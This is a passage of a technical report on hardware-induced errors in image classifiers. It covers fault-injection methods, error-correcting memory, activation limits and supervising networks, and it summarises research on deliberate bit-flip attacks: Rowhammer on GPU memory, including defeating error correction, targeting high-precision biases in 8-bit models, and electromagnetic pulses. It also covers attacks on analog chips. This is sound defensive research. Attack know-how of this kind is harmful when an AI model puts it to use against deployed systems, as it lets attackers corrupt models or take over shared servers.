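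In every part of the chip, fewer than 40% of the values in the last group had exactly one flipped bit, whereas an earlier study of ordinary processors had reported 72% to 98%. Higher-order bits flipped less often, and exponent bits flipped least often. Tung and colleagues attribute this to the simpler circuits that handle exponents.

These are shares of wrong values, not of faults, and an average silent case contained about 24,000 wrong values, so a few very destructive defects can dominate the statistics. Defects in the logic that schedules work often corrupted 20% to 75% of the output of one of the chip's processing blocks, while defects in the arithmetic circuits usually corrupted much less. The zeros also depend on the set-up, because the output memory contained zeros at the start and they stayed there when a defect prevented a task from running. In a working system, the same memory might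 hold values from the previous image.

Single-flip experiments therefore exaggerate the harm from one wrong value, because they flip the top exponent bit as often as any other, while real GPU defects seldom change it. But they also understate how much a defect can corrupt, because they change only one value, once. A defective GPU can corrupt thousands of values in a regular pattern every time it runs the same calculation.

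Researchers who inject one flip per run often justify this by citing earlier results on ordinary programs, where single and multiple flips led to similar rates of wrong output. The rates may also be roughly similar in vision models if all the flips fall within one number. Two random flips in a 32-bit weight hit the top exponent bit in 6.2% of cases, compared with 3.1% for a single flip, so the risk doubles but remains small. Similar rates are much less plausible when a fault wipes out half of a layer. The gate-level study can't settle the question because it ran isolated calculations rather than complete vision models and covered permanent defects rather than soft errors.

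### Vision models in a neutron beam

Particle beams let researchers test complete models on real chips without assuming what form a fault takes. *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* tested YOLO, Faster R-CNN and a ResNet classifier on two NVIDIA GPUs in neutron beams at laboratories in Britain and the United States. The beams delivered about 3.5 million neutrons per square centimetre every second, compared with the normal 13 an hour at sea level. Even so, fewer than one run in 1,000 produced an error, so two particles almost never disturbed the same run. Up to 61% of the errors on the neural networks were critical, meaning they changed a detection or a class.

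The researchers then tried to reproduce YOLOv3's errors by injecting faults into machine instructions. They flipped single bits, replaced single results with random numbers, and corrupted whole warps. A warp is a group of 32 parallel threads that an NVIDIA chip executes together, so a fault in the shared control logic can corrupt all 32 results. The rate of wrong detections in the beam was 8.66 times the rate with single flips, but very close to the rate with these larger faults.

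The real discrepancy may be even larger, because the researchers ran the injections on images where the beam had already caused critical errors, and these images may be more sensitive than average.

This is the most direct evidence against treating single and multiple flips as equivalent, at least for soft errors on GPUs. A factor of nearly nine is important to an engineer whose chip is close to the 10 FIT limit, but it has little effect on the comparison with a classifier's own dangerous mistakes, where the gap is far larger.

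### Why the level of injection matters

At the software level, researchers change a weight or an activation, which is fast and requires no knowledge of the chip. At the instruction level, they change the result of a machine instruction, and some of those instructions compute memory addresses instead of image features. Simulating the chip's registers and caches, or its individual gates, is closer to the physical event but much slower. Exposing the chip to a beam is the most realistic method, but it shows only the final output, not where the error began.

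Tests at these levels can give different answers about which of two programs is safer. Papadimitriou and Gizopoulos compared the levels in *Demystifying the System Vulnerability Stack*, using ordinary programs on simulated Arm processors. A sorting program seemed about half as vulnerable as a checksum program when faults were injected in software, but almost twice as vulnerable when they were injected in the simulated hardware. They also tested a software technique for detecting faults, which appeared to reduce vulnerability by a factor of up to 3.3 at the software level. In the full simulation, however, the protected programs were up to 30% more vulnerable than the originals.

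Adding protection to a program changes how it uses the hardware, for example how long its data stay in a cache where a particle can hit them. Some faults also strike a result after the program has finished with it but before it leaves the chip, and software-level injection cannot reproduce these.

A similar gap exists for neural networks. Esposito, Guerrero-Balaguera and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Different Fault Injection Abstractions*, injected permanent faults into three small image classifiers. Corrupted weights never crashed the program, but up to 47.5% of the faults in a GPU's registers did, often because they produced an invalid memory address. A crash is also a problem for a car, but the system can detect it.

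### How many faults a test needs

Even at one level, there are usually too many possible faults to try them all. The standard formula for the size of a random sample is

n = z² p(1 − p) / e²,

where p is the expected failure rate, e is the acceptable margin of error, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence or 2.58 for 99%. With p = 0.5, the most demanding case, and a margin of five percentage points at 95% confidence, n is 385, the number that Munir used. A margin of one point at 99% confidence requires about 16,600 faults. Anyone who wants a separate estimate for every layer and bit position has to repeat this many times over.

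*TreeFI* describes a way to reduce the number by using the fact that a flip's effect depends on the value it hits. For each layer and bit position, a program records how often each value occurs and divides the values into intervals within which the flip changes a number by a similar amount. It then injects most faults into intervals that are common and whose outcome is hard to predict. The overall estimate weights each interval by its frequency:

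failure rate = Σ (share of values in the interval × failure rate in the interval).

Suppose a flip never changes the label for 95% of a layer's values and changes it half the time for the other 5%, so the overall rate is 2.5%. A random sample of 1,000 faults estimates this rate with a standard error of about 0.5 percentage points. Putting all 1,000 faults into the sensitive 5% lowers the standard error to 0.08 points, and 26 faults there would match the standard error of the original sample. Nobody knows in advance which intervals are harmless, so the method tests all of them.

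For activations in ResNet8, the method needed 34,934 faults and 28 minutes, compared with 740,354 faults and more than seven hours for an earlier sampling method. ResNet8 is small enough to test all 9.4 million possible faults in the experiment, and the estimates stayed within one point of the exhaustive result. The saving was largest for a bigger ImageNet model, at a factor of 72. For weights, it was smaller, at a factor of 6 to 18, because their values vary less.

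The margin of error covers only sampling error. All of these faults are single bit flips made in software, and whether such flips are realistic is outside TreeFI's scope. An estimate can therefore be within one percentage point of the exhaustive result and still be several times too low for the actual chip.

### Error-correcting memory

Error-correcting memory stores a few check bits with each group of data bits. Raji, Zaree and Soroush (2025), in *An ECC-based Fault Tolerance Approach for DNNs*, describe the common type, which corrects one flipped bit and detects two. A small version with four data bits shows how it works. Number seven bits from 1 to 7, and let bits 1, 2 and 4 be the check bits. Each check bit takes the value that makes the number of ones in its group even:

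- Check bit 1 covers positions 1, 3, 5 and 7.
- Check bit 2 covers positions 2, 3, 6 and 7.
- Check bit 4 covers positions 4, 5, 6 and 7.

If bit 6 flips, the second and third checks fail, and 2 + 4 = 6 gives the position of the error. An eighth bit makes the number of ones even across the whole group. One flip makes that number odd, and a second makes it even again. So if a position check fails while the overall count is even, two bits have flipped, and the memory can report the error but not correct it.

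The extra memory needed for error correction depends on the length of the group. A 64-bit word needs 8 check bits, or 12.5% more memory, and a 16-bit word needs 6, or 37.5%. Raji and colleagues add a circuit that sets a weight to zero when two of its bits have flipped, for a total of 47.5% more chip area. Zero is a sensible replacement because most trained weights are close to it. They report a large gain in accuracy over ordinary error correction, but they tested a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, with one bit in ten flipped, far more than soft errors cause.

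In the neutron beam, error-correcting memory reduced total errors about tenfold but did not reduce critical errors. Check bits protect a number only while it is in storage. If a defective multiplier or scheduler delivers a wrong number, the memory calculates check bits that match the wrong number and stores both. All 25,000 silent corruptions in Tung and colleagues' simulation occurred on a GPU with error-correcting caches and memory.

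### Limits on activation values

Ranger, which forces unusually large activations back into their normal range, performed well against single bit flips in software. Esposito and colleagues tested it and two related methods under two kinds of fault. Swap ReLU6 replaces ReLU with a version that never exceeds 6, and Adaptive Clipper limits the activations and trains the weights further. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Both tests had a similar share of wrong bits, at most one in 100,000.

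| Condition | Unprotected | Adaptive Clipper | Swap ReLU6 | Ranger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No faults | 88.14% | 84.13% | 72.80% | 88.14% |
| Flipped bits in weights | 30.66% | 41.26% | 30.64% | 43.92% |
| Permanent fault in a GPU arithmetic unit | 67.27% | 50.35% | 71.70% | 42.53% |

The ranking of the three methods reversed completely between the two tests. Ranger was the best against flipped weights, but it made the network worse when the arithmetic unit was faulty. Swap ReLU6 was the worst against flipped weights and the best with a faulty arithmetic unit, although it lowers accuracy by 15 points when there are no faults. The ranking did not reverse at a lower rate of wrong bits, where Ranger came first in both tests.

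A limit on activations catches the enormous values that most harmful flips produce, but misses wrong values within the normal range. Zero is always in that range after ReLU, and about half of the wrong values from the simulated GPU were zeros. A check for NaN and infinity would have caught 1% of the wrong values. The limiting step may also fail, since it runs on the same faulty hardware as the rest of the network. Evaluating this protection with single flips in software therefore tests it mainly against the faults it handles best.

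### A second network that checks the first

*ESupNNet* (Cano-Páez, Entrena and Lindoso, 2026) leaves the classifier unchanged and adds a small network that examines its scores for all classes. Each class produces a typical pattern of scores, and the added network learns to recognise when the scores don't match the predicted class. In the paper's example, a flipped weight made a digit classifier read a 5 as a 7. The score for "6" was among the highest, whereas for real sevens it is usually the lowest.

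To train the supervising network for an ImageNet ResNet-50, the researchers collected 800,000 sets of scores. Half came from runs in which a flipped bit had caused a wrong label, a quarter from runs with a harmless flip, and a quarter from runs without any fault. The supervising network adds 0.86% to the number of parameters. It detected 92.31% of the errors and raised a false alarm in 3.79% of the other cases.

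The false alarms are a bigger problem than their rate suggests, because real faults are so rare. If the same rate holds for ordinary video at 30 frames per second, the system would raise more than one false alarm per second. If one harmful fault occurred per hour, there would be about 4,400 false alarms for each real detection. With a stricter threshold, the system would raise fewer false alarms but miss more errors. These rates also exclude the roughly 19% of ImageNet images that ResNet-50 mislabels even without a fault.

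Results were mixed when many bits flipped at once. At one flip per million bits, the supervised system's accuracy was 18 points above its fault-free value for ResNet-50 and 16 points below it for EfficientNetV2, another ImageNet classifier. The training data contained only single flips.

The supervising network detects errors but does not correct them. Cano-Páez and colleagues advise reloading the weights and repeating the calculation after an alarm. Reloading removes a flipped bit from memory, but a defective circuit would probably produce the same wrong answer.

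## Bit flips chosen by an attacker

Random faults rarely change a vision model's answer, because most of them land where they do little harm. An attacker who can influence where a bit flips has better odds. Suppose a model has N stored bits, and let loss(b) be the accuracy it loses when bit b flips. A random flip costs on average

(1/N) Σ loss(b),

while an attacker with a free choice of one flip can cost the model

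max loss(b).

A model with a billion bits can have an average loss close to zero and still contain a bit that makes the model useless when flipped.

### Rowhammer

A computer's main memory stores each bit as a small electric charge in a cell, and the cells lie in tightly packed rows. The charge leaks, so the memory refreshes every row many times a second. Each access to a row slightly disturbs the neighbouring rows. If a program accesses one row often enough between two refreshes, a bit in a neighbouring row can flip. This effect, called Rowhammer, is a security problem because the neighbouring row may hold another user's data, which the program has no permission to change.

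To use Rowhammer, an attacker needs only permission to run a program that shares memory chips with the victim's model, not physical access to the machine. The attacker's choice of bits is limited, however, because only some cells are weak enough to flip, and their positions differ from chip to chip.

### Almost half of the weights

In 2019, *Terminal Brain Damage* reported how much accuracy a single flipped bit can cost. The researchers tested 19 classifiers with 32-bit floating-point weights: eight for handwritten digits, six for CIFAR-10 and five for ImageNet. They called a weight vulnerable if flipping one particular bit in it caused a relative accuracy drop of more than 10%, where

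relative accuracy drop = (accuracy before − accuracy after) ÷ accuracy before.

A model that falls from 80% to 72% is exactly at this threshold.

For the digit classifiers, the researchers flipped every bit of every weight. The same test on VGG16, an ImageNet network with 138 million weights, would have taken about 942 days. So for the ImageNet models they flipped only the top exponent bit, in random samples of 20,000 weights. Between 40.8% (InceptionV3) and 49.0% (DenseNet161) of the weights were vulnerable. The true shares may be slightly higher, because flipping other bits can also do damage.

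The share of vulnerable weights is close to half because ReLU removes most of the enormous negative values, so most of the vulnerable weights are positive. Replacing ReLU in a digit classifier with a variant that lets negative values through raised the share from 50.2% to 99.2%.

Most of the models had at least one weight in which flipping a single bit removed more than 90% of the model's accuracy. With ten classes, that is about as large as the loss can get, because a model that always gives the same answer is still right about 10% of the time.

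A random flip is much less dangerous than one chosen by an attacker. It hits the top exponent bit one time in 32, and in VGG16 42.1% of flips to that bit reduce accuracy by more than 10%, so the chance of such a loss is about 42.1% ÷ 32 = 1.3%. An attacker can choose among about 58 million flips that do this much damage.

Defences that reduce the average damage can still leave an attacker many weights to target. When the researchers limited AlexNet's activations to the largest values seen in normal operation, the share of vulnerable weights fell from 47.3% to 5.3% with no loss of accuracy. That makes a damaging random flip about nine times rarer. But an attacker needs only one vulnerable weight, and 5.3% of AlexNet's 61 million weights is more than three million.

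The researchers also simulated Rowhammer attacks on VGG16, using records of bit flips from 12 real memory set-ups. In the harder scenario for the attacker, the attacker flipped bits blindly in the memory of the program running the model. The model lost more than 10% of its accuracy in an average of 15.6 of the 25 runs per set-up. The number was 24 for the memory with the most weak cells and 1 for the memory with the fewest. In that one successful run, a single flip removed 99.92% of the model's accuracy and left it worse than random guessing. Only 6 of the 300 runs crashed the program, so a crash would rarely have alerted an operator to the attack.

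A blind attacker cannot control which bits flip but causes far more flips than occur naturally. At a 1.3% chance of serious damage per flip, 53 random flips in the weights are enough for an even chance of such damage.

### Graphics cards

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, demonstrated the first Rowhammer flips on a separate graphics card, which has its own type of memory. The card was NVIDIA's RTX A6000, a workstation model that cloud companies also rent out. The researchers found eight flips in the four memory banks they tested and used four of them against ImageNet classifiers with 16-bit floating-point weights. This format has five exponent bits, so flipping the top one from 0 to 1 multiplies a typical weight by 65,536, turning 0.01 into about 655.

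The table shows accuracy before and after one bit flip. Each result is the worst of 50 attempts. Each attempt used the same weak memory cell to corrupt a different, randomly chosen weight.

| Model | No flip | Flip in the top exponent bit | Flip in a fraction bit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | 56.66% | 0.10% | 56.64% |
| VGG16 | 72.22% | 0.08% | 72.20% |
| ResNet50 | 80.26% | 0.08% | 80.24% |
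| DenseNet161 | 77.20% | 0.08% | 77.20% |
| InceptionV3 | 69.92% | 0.04% | 69.84% |

Random guessing would score 0.1%. The table does not show the typical attempt. With the exponent flip, the largest relative drop in accuracy, averaged over the models, was only 20% after two attempts but more than 99% after eight. The attacker therefore needed several attempts but did not need to know which weights matter.

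The attack also required the attacker to share the card with the victim and error-correcting memory to be off. None of the eight flips lined up with the top exponent bit of a 32-bit weight, which limited the damage to 32-bit models. Two other NVIDIA cards, the A100 and a laptop RTX 3080, showed no flips, possibly because their memory is more resistant or because built-in error correction hid any that occurred.

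NVIDIA responded in July 2025 by urging customers to switch on error correction (The Hacker News, 2025). On the A6000, this uses 6.5% of the memory and slows machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%. It stopped GPUHammer because no group of protected bits had more than one flip, which the memory could correct.

A year later, *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) overcame this defence with a stronger attack. With error correction off, the attack produced about 114,000 flips per gigabyte on the A6000, compared with 16 for GPUHammer, and it also produced large numbers of flips on the A4000, A4500 and A5000. With so many flips, two or three sometimes fall into the same protected group, which is more than the memory can correct.

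With error correction on, the A6000 had about one uncorrectable error per hour of attack. Each one stopped every program on the card until a reset. The test produced 94 such errors but only one silent corruption, in which three bits flipped and the correction produced another wrong value. For a vision model, error correction therefore still turns most potential wrong labels into visible crashes. But the researchers also used these errors to take control of the host computer, which would let an attacker rewrite the model without flipping any more bits.

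NVIDIA updated its guidance in August 2026. According to OSG (2026), which coordinates shared computing for research, the company still recommends error correction but no longer treats it as sufficient by itself. It advises customers to also use hardware isolation that limits which parts of the host's memory a card can reach, monitor corrected errors and unexpected resets, and review who shares each card. A driver update alone does not fix the problem. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* notes that the researchers go further and advise against sharing a card between users who do not trust each other. The researchers found no flips on the cards they tested with newer or different types of memory.

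These conditions make Rowhammer mainly a threat to models on shared servers. A car's computer does not normally run strangers' programs, so an attacker would have to break into it first.

### Why 8-bit weights help, and what they leave exposed

Many deployed models store their weights as 8-bit integers to save memory and time. Each weight is an integer q multiplied by a fixed scale s, so flipping bit k changes its value by

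s × 2^k, where k is at most 7.

If a layer's weights lie between −0.5 and 0.5, the step size s is about 0.004, and the worst flip changes a weight by 128 × 0.004, or about 0.5. The weight has no exponent bits, so a flip can't make it enormous. In *Terminal Brain Damage*, converting a digit classifier to 8-bit weights reduced the share of vulnerable weights from 49% to zero.

Several well-chosen flips can together greatly reduce a model's accuracy. *BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier attack that reduced an 8-bit ResNet-18's accuracy on ImageNet from 69.8% to 0.1% by flipping 13 of its 93 million bits. Such attacks normally require the exact weights and some test data, and each chosen bit must be stored in a weak memory cell.

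An attacker can do without the exact weights because software usually keeps a few of an "8-bit" model's numbers at higher precision. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026) examines these numbers. In image classifiers, they are mainly the biases, constants that a layer adds to its sums of products. The sums need 32 bits to avoid overflow, so the biases are 32-bit integers too.

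The scale of a bias is the product of the weight scale and the input scale. If these are 0.004 and 0.02, the bias scale is 0.00008. Flipping the lowest bit of the bias changes it by only 0.00008, but flipping bit 30 changes it by 0.00008 × 2³⁰, or about 86,000. If the layer's outputs normally lie between 0 and 5, a flip in any of the upper 16 bits shifts the bias by more than that range. The layer adds the same bias at every position in the image, so one wrong bias can corrupt an entire channel of features.

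In a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, one random flip among the high-precision numbers reduced accuracy by a median of 75 percentage points, while the median loss from a flip among the 8-bit weights was zero. These weights make up 90.3% to 99.8% of the bits in the six smaller networks in the study, so random flips almost always land among them. Even 64 random flips left the median accuracy of most models practically unchanged. The models therefore tolerate random flips on average because few of their bits hold high-precision numbers, but an attacker can target those numbers without knowing their values.

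Abumandour and colleagues tested this with Rowhammer on a real server with ordinary main memory. Their attacker knew each model's architecture but not its weights. The table shows the five vision models. The first four classify CIFAR-10 images, and MobileNetV1 detects whether a picture contains a person.

| Model | Accuracy before | Median accuracy after | Always the most common class | Average flips in exposed numbers |
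| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet8 | 78.0% | 11.1% | 11.2% | 3.0 |
| ResNet18 | 95.9% | 10.1% | 11.2% | 13.9 |
| ResNet50 | 96.1% | 13.4% | 11.2% | 10.0 |
| DenseNet121 | 82.2% | 11.5% | 11.2% | 2.5 |
| MobileNetV1 | 85.4% | 50.2% | 50.0% | 5.3 |

These tasks use small images, and the result could differ for an ImageNet model, although the mechanism does not depend on the dataset. Storing the weights in 4 or 6 bits did not help because the biases stayed at 32 bits.

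Limiting activations, which worked well for AlexNet's 32-bit weights, had no effect against this attack. An 8-bit network already clips each layer's output to its normal range, but the attack still succeeded because a channel stuck at its normal maximum is wrong for most images. Taking the answer from a randomly chosen point in the network raised the median number of flips needed for ResNet18 only from 4 to 6. A remedy with less overhead might be to keep a protected spare copy of the high-precision numbers, which take up very little memory. The attacker would then have to search for combinations of flips in the 8-bit weights, which is harder but still possible, as the 13-flip attack shows.

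### Electromagnetic pulses

An attacker with physical access can disturb a chip without running any program on it. In *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2*, Kučerák, Breier and Hou (2026) removed the casing of a commercial inference stick and used a small coil to fire short electromagnetic pulses at its chip. The stick ran three ImageNet classifiers with clean accuracies between 70.9% and 78.1% on 512 test images. The table gives the outcomes of 256 single pulses per model, each fired during classification.

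| Outcome | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | VGG-11 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy within one point of normal | 57.0% | 47.7% | 25.0% |
| Smaller change in accuracy | 0.4% | 2.7% | 16.0% |
| Accuracy collapses until the model is reloaded | 23.8% | 30.9% | 18.8% |
| Device stops responding | 18.8% | 18.8% | 40.2% |

After a collapse, accuracy was below 5%. In some cases, the stick gave every image the same label. It reported no error, and the wrong answers continued until the researchers reloaded the model.

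About a fifth to a third of the pulses ruined the model, even though the attacker could choose only the location and timing of a pulse, not a particular bit. These rates don't measure how often natural interference would do the same, because the researchers had selected a place on the chip and a pulse strength that often caused errors.

Pulses fired at the idle stick after a model was loaded caused a collapse in 18% to 29% of trials. Checking the model only when it is loaded would miss these collapses. Kučerák and colleagues suggest regularly classifying a reference image with a known output, which would reveal a collapse without changing the device. They also suggest repeating classifications and taking a vote, but repeated runs on the same corrupted model would presumably give the same wrong answer, so a vote would need a second device or a fresh copy of the model.

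### Monitors inside the chip

BARE-AI is a design for detecting such changes continuously. Counters built into the accelerator record statistics for each layer, such as the share of activations that are zero, how widely the values spread, and how far they have drifted from a stored profile of the intact model. A small classifier on the chip uses these statistics to detect tampering with the weights. If it detects any, the system identifies the layers that have changed most and resets weights far outside their layer's usual range.

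Rahaman and colleagues report a detection accuracy of up to 98% for vision models and 74% to 95% for language models. After the repair, the vision models returned to almost their original accuracy. In a simulated chip design, the monitors added less than 3% to energy use and less than 4% to chip area. They also added about 10% to the time per image, or about 6% with a less demanding setting. This overhead stays the same however many bits an attacker flips, whereas error-correcting memory needs more check bits for each additional flip it has to correct.

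An accuracy of "up to 98%" is a best case, and it counts missed attacks and false alarms together. Because attacks are rare, nearly all alarms would be false even if the false-alarm rate were low, as with the supervising network for ResNet-50.

Flips that ruin the whole model should be the easiest to notice. In Abumandour and colleagues' ResNet18, a typical flip among the high-precision numbers changed 54% of all activations by more than 10%. *Terminal Brain Damage* also describes subtler attacks, in which a single flip made a classifier mislabel one chosen image but reduced its overall accuracy by less than 5%. Such flips were rarer than the destructive ones, but they would barely change the statistics for other images or, probably, the answer to a reference image.

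### A hardware fault with an adversarial cause

Bit flips chosen by an attacker are hardware-induced errors under this report's definitions. But the attacker selects the fault, as in an adversarial attack, so neither the usual measurement for hardware errors nor the one for adversarial attacks applies.

A fault rate in FIT describes how often particles or defects corrupt a chip. On the A6000, GPUThor caused an uncorrectable error about once an hour despite error correction. That is about a billion FIT, or 100 million times the limit for a self-driving car's chip. This rate depends on how long somebody runs the attack and could not be predicted from a soft-error test. The probability that a random fault changes the label is equally uninformative about an attack, because the attacker doesn't pick faults at random.

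Robust accuracy does not cover the problem either, since it measures the intact model on altered images. Adversarial training makes a classifier resist small changes to its input, but a flipped exponent bit changes a weight by a factor of thousands or more. The closest equivalent would be a perturbation budget for the memory:

A(k) = the lowest accuracy that any set of at most k bit flips can cause.

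A(0) is the clean accuracy. The experiments give upper limits for other values, because a better-chosen set of flips might reduce accuracy further. For the 16-bit ResNet50 in the GPUHammer study, A(1) is at most 0.02%, the accuracy measured after another exponent flip. For the 8-bit ResNet-18 attacked with 13 flips, A(13) is at most 0.1%.

A realistic budget must also specify which bits the attacker can reach, and this depends on the memory chip and the best attack available. GPUThor caused about 7,000 times as many flips on an A6000 as GPUHammer did.

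## Hardware that computes slightly differently each time

The run-to-run noise of an analog chip makes a network somewhat less accurate, but it may also thwart an attacker whose altered image works only if the network behaves exactly as expected. Lammie, Büchel and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on an IBM chip in *The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing*. Results from ordinary graphics processors (GPUs) also vary slightly, because GPUs do not always add numbers in the same order.

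### How an analog chip multiplies

The chip stores each weight as a conductance, a measure of how easily current flows through a device. IBM's devices use phase-change memory, a material that switches between a glassy and a crystalline state and can hold many conductance levels, as *The Role of Phase-Change Memory in Edge Computing and Analog In-Memory Computing* explains. The crystalline state conducts better, so a partly crystalline device has a conductance in between.

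The devices sit at the crossings of a grid of wires called a crossbar. The chip applies a layer's inputs to the rows as voltages. By Ohm's law, the current through each device is its voltage times its conductance, and the currents in a column add up. The total in column j is therefore

I_j = V₁G₁ⱼ + V₂G₂ⱼ + … + VₙGₙⱼ,

which is the sum of products that the layer needs. A converter at the end of the column turns the current into a digital number. IBM's chip has 64 crossbars of 256 by 256 cells, enough for about 4.2 million weights. A conductance can't be negative, so each cell has separate devices for positive and negative weights.

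Take a column with two devices of 50 and 100 microsiemens, and inputs of 0.2 and 0.1 volts. Each device carries 10 microamperes, and the column delivers 20. Three kinds of noise can change this result:

- Programming noise is the error made when the chip writes a conductance. If the first device ends up at 53 instead of 50, it carries 10.6 microamperes in every run until the next programming.
- Read noise is a fluctuation of the conductance during use. The second device may act like 99 microsiemens in one run and 102 in the next, and carry 9.9 and then 10.2 microamperes.
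- Output noise arises in the amplifiers and other circuits at the end of the column. It may add 0.3 microamperes to the total, whatever the inputs are.

If the first input is 0 volts, the programming error has no effect, but the output noise remains. The conductances also drift, which in Lammie and colleagues' simulation lowered accuracy from 87.06% to 83.71% after a day and to 80.87% after a week.

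### Five platforms and three attacks

The researchers trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10, then retrained it with random noise on its weights so that it would tolerate the chip's errors. They compared five ways of running the network. Attack success is the share of images, among those the model labelled correctly before the attack, that the attack makes it mislabel. The paper plots attack success as curves without stating the values, so the last column gives only the ranking.

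| Platform | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original network, 32-bit floating point | 88.42% | Highest |
| Retrained network, 32-bit floating point | 87.80% | Lower |
| Simulated digital accelerator with 4-bit weights | 86.56% | Lower still |
| Simulated analog chip | 84.85% | Close to the real chip |
| Real analog chip | 84.31% | Lowest |

The three attacks were PGD, which follows the gradient; Square, which tries random changes to square patches; and OnePixel, which alters only a few pixels. For each attack, the researchers increased the number of steps and the size of the change together, stopping before a person would label the image differently. Against a floating-point network, PGD succeeded on 85.34% of images with two steps, and OnePixel succeeded on 64.81% by changing three pixels.

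The researchers used the simulated chip to design the attacks on the real chip, but designed every other attack on the platform it targeted. The resulting advantage for the real chip was probably small, because the simulated chip resisted direct attacks about as well. A simulation with photographs of 10,000 plant and animal species produced a similar ranking. In that simulation, the analog chip lowered accuracy from 60.09% to 57.66%.

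Some of the improvement doesn't require an analog chip. The retrained network resisted attacks better than the original even when run in floating point, and retraining lowered accuracy by only 0.62 points. *Nonideality-aware training makes memristive networks more robust to adversarial attacks* (2025) also reports that training networks to tolerate the flaws of analog devices significantly improves robustness, even with limited knowledge of those flaws.

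### When fewer successful attacks make up for lower accuracy

The measure of attack success leaves out images that the model mislabels anyway, so it does not include the chip's loss of 4.11 points. To include that loss, multiply the two rates:

correct under attack = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success).

On a noisy chip, this product is the share of images that the model labels correctly both before and during the attack. In some of the "successful" attacks, noise alone may have changed the label.

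If attacks succeed on 10% of the images that the floating-point model labels correctly, its accuracy falls from 88.42% to 88.42% × 0.90 = 79.6%. The chip starts at 84.31%, so it can match that accuracy only if attacks succeed on at most 1 − 79.6/84.31 = 5.6% of the images it labels correctly. The table repeats this calculation for other attack success rates.

| Attack success on the floating-point model | Its correct answers under attack | Break-even attack success on the chip |
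| --- | --- | --- |
| 4.6% | 84.3% | 0% |
| 10% | 79.6% | 5.6% |
| 50% | 44.2% | 47.6% |
| 85.3% | 13.0% | 84.6% |

Against weak attacks, the chip has to prevent nearly half of the successes to break even, and it can't break even at all if the attack success rate is below 4.6%. Against strong attacks, a small improvement is enough. The chip may therefore provide a net benefit at the strong end of the published curves but a net loss at the weak end.

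The break-even point is easier to reach when the chip is compared with a digital accelerator that runs the retrained network, which has an accuracy of 86.56%. If attacks succeed on 10% of the images the accelerator labels correctly, the chip breaks even at an attack success rate of 7.6%.

All of these figures assume that somebody attacks every image. Suppose, purely for illustration, that attacks succeed 50% of the time on the floating-point model and 30% of the time on the chip. If only a share q of images is under attack, the two are equally accurate when

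88.42 × (1 − 0.5q) = 84.31 × (1 − 0.3q),

which gives q = 22%. With fewer attacks than that, the floating-point model makes fewer mistakes overall.

### Type, size and recurrence of the noise

To find out which kind of noise helps, Lammie and colleagues simulated chips that each had only one source of noise. The noise affected either the weights or the column outputs, and it was either fixed once, like an error in programming the chip, or redrawn during use. They set each noise source to a level that lowered accuracy by five percentage points.

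Output noise reduced attack success more than weight noise that lowered accuracy by the same amount. The real chip, which has both kinds of noise, fell in between. Adding more noise protected the network more but also lowered accuracy. Weight noise alone had to lower accuracy by about 5 points to protect the network as well as the real chip does, and it helped much less when the drop was only 1 or 2.5 points.

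Lammie and colleagues conclude that the type of noise matters (whether its effect depends on the input) but its location does not. In their experiment, however, the effect of weight noise always depended on the input and the effect of output noise never did, so either type or location could explain the difference.

Whether the noise was fixed or changed in every run made no difference to average accuracy or attack success. This undermines the most natural explanation of the chip's robustness, that attackers can't predict its behavior. A chip with only programming noise is a deterministic network with slightly wrong weights, yet it resists attacks as well as one whose noise changes. An attacker who could measure those weights accurately should therefore be able to attack the chip like any other network.

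### Attacks with access to the chip

Lammie and colleagues tested PGD and OnePixel attacks on 1,000 images, assuming the attacker had full access to the chip. PGD requires a gradient, which the chip can't compute. The attacker therefore sent 2,000 random inputs through each crossbar and calculated the weights that best fit the outputs. At each attack step, the attacker ran the image on the chip, recorded the inputs to every layer and the final scores, and used them with the estimated weights to compute the gradient in software.

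These attacks worked better on the chip than attacks designed with the simulation, but they still succeeded less often than attacks on the digital accelerator made with the same kind of access. So access removed part of the protection, though the published curves don't give exact numbers for how much.

*On the Intrinsic Robustness of NVM Crossbars Against Adversarial Attacks* (Roy, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2020) reports a much larger loss in simulations of a different analog technology, crossbars of resistive memory, whose errors come largely from the resistance of wires and contacts. The table gives accuracy in percent for the least exact crossbar, whose outputs deviated from the ideal by 26% on average. The attack was PGD with 30 steps and a budget of 1/255.

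| Dataset | Clean, digital | Clean, crossbar | Attacked, digital | Attacked, crossbar unknown to attacker | Attacked, attacker has the same crossbar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.44 | 88.34 | 19.64 | 54.98 | 28.84 |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.42 | 55.48 | 5.78 | 28.47 | 9.73 |
| ImageNet | 69.56 | 62.50 | 0.40 | 10.30 | 0.80 |

When the attacker did not know about the crossbar, CIFAR-10 accuracy under attack was 35 points higher on the crossbar than on digital hardware. Giving the attacker an identical crossbar removed about three quarters of that gain on CIFAR-10 and almost all of the gain on ImageNet. The remaining ImageNet gain, from 0.40% to 0.80%, is four images out of 1,000, while the crossbar lowered clean accuracy by seven points. The attacker with crossbar access could have been stronger still, because the gradient calculation assumed ideal multiplication.

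The attacked accuracies in this table already include the clean-image loss, unlike those in the IBM study, so they need no further correction. The simulation also produces the same errors whenever the inputs are the same. The protection came from the attacker not knowing the hardware, which is consistent with Lammie and colleagues' finding that noise can have an effect even if it doesn't change between runs.

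An attacker who assumes the wrong analog hardware can do worse than one who assumes perfect digital hardware. When Roy and colleagues attacked their most exact crossbar, it kept 17.56% accuracy on CIFAR-10 if the attacker assumed perfect digital hardware, but 43.45% if the attacker designed the attack using their least exact crossbar. Lammie and colleagues similarly argue that an attack made for one chip is specific to that chip, which would make it hard to attack many chips at once.

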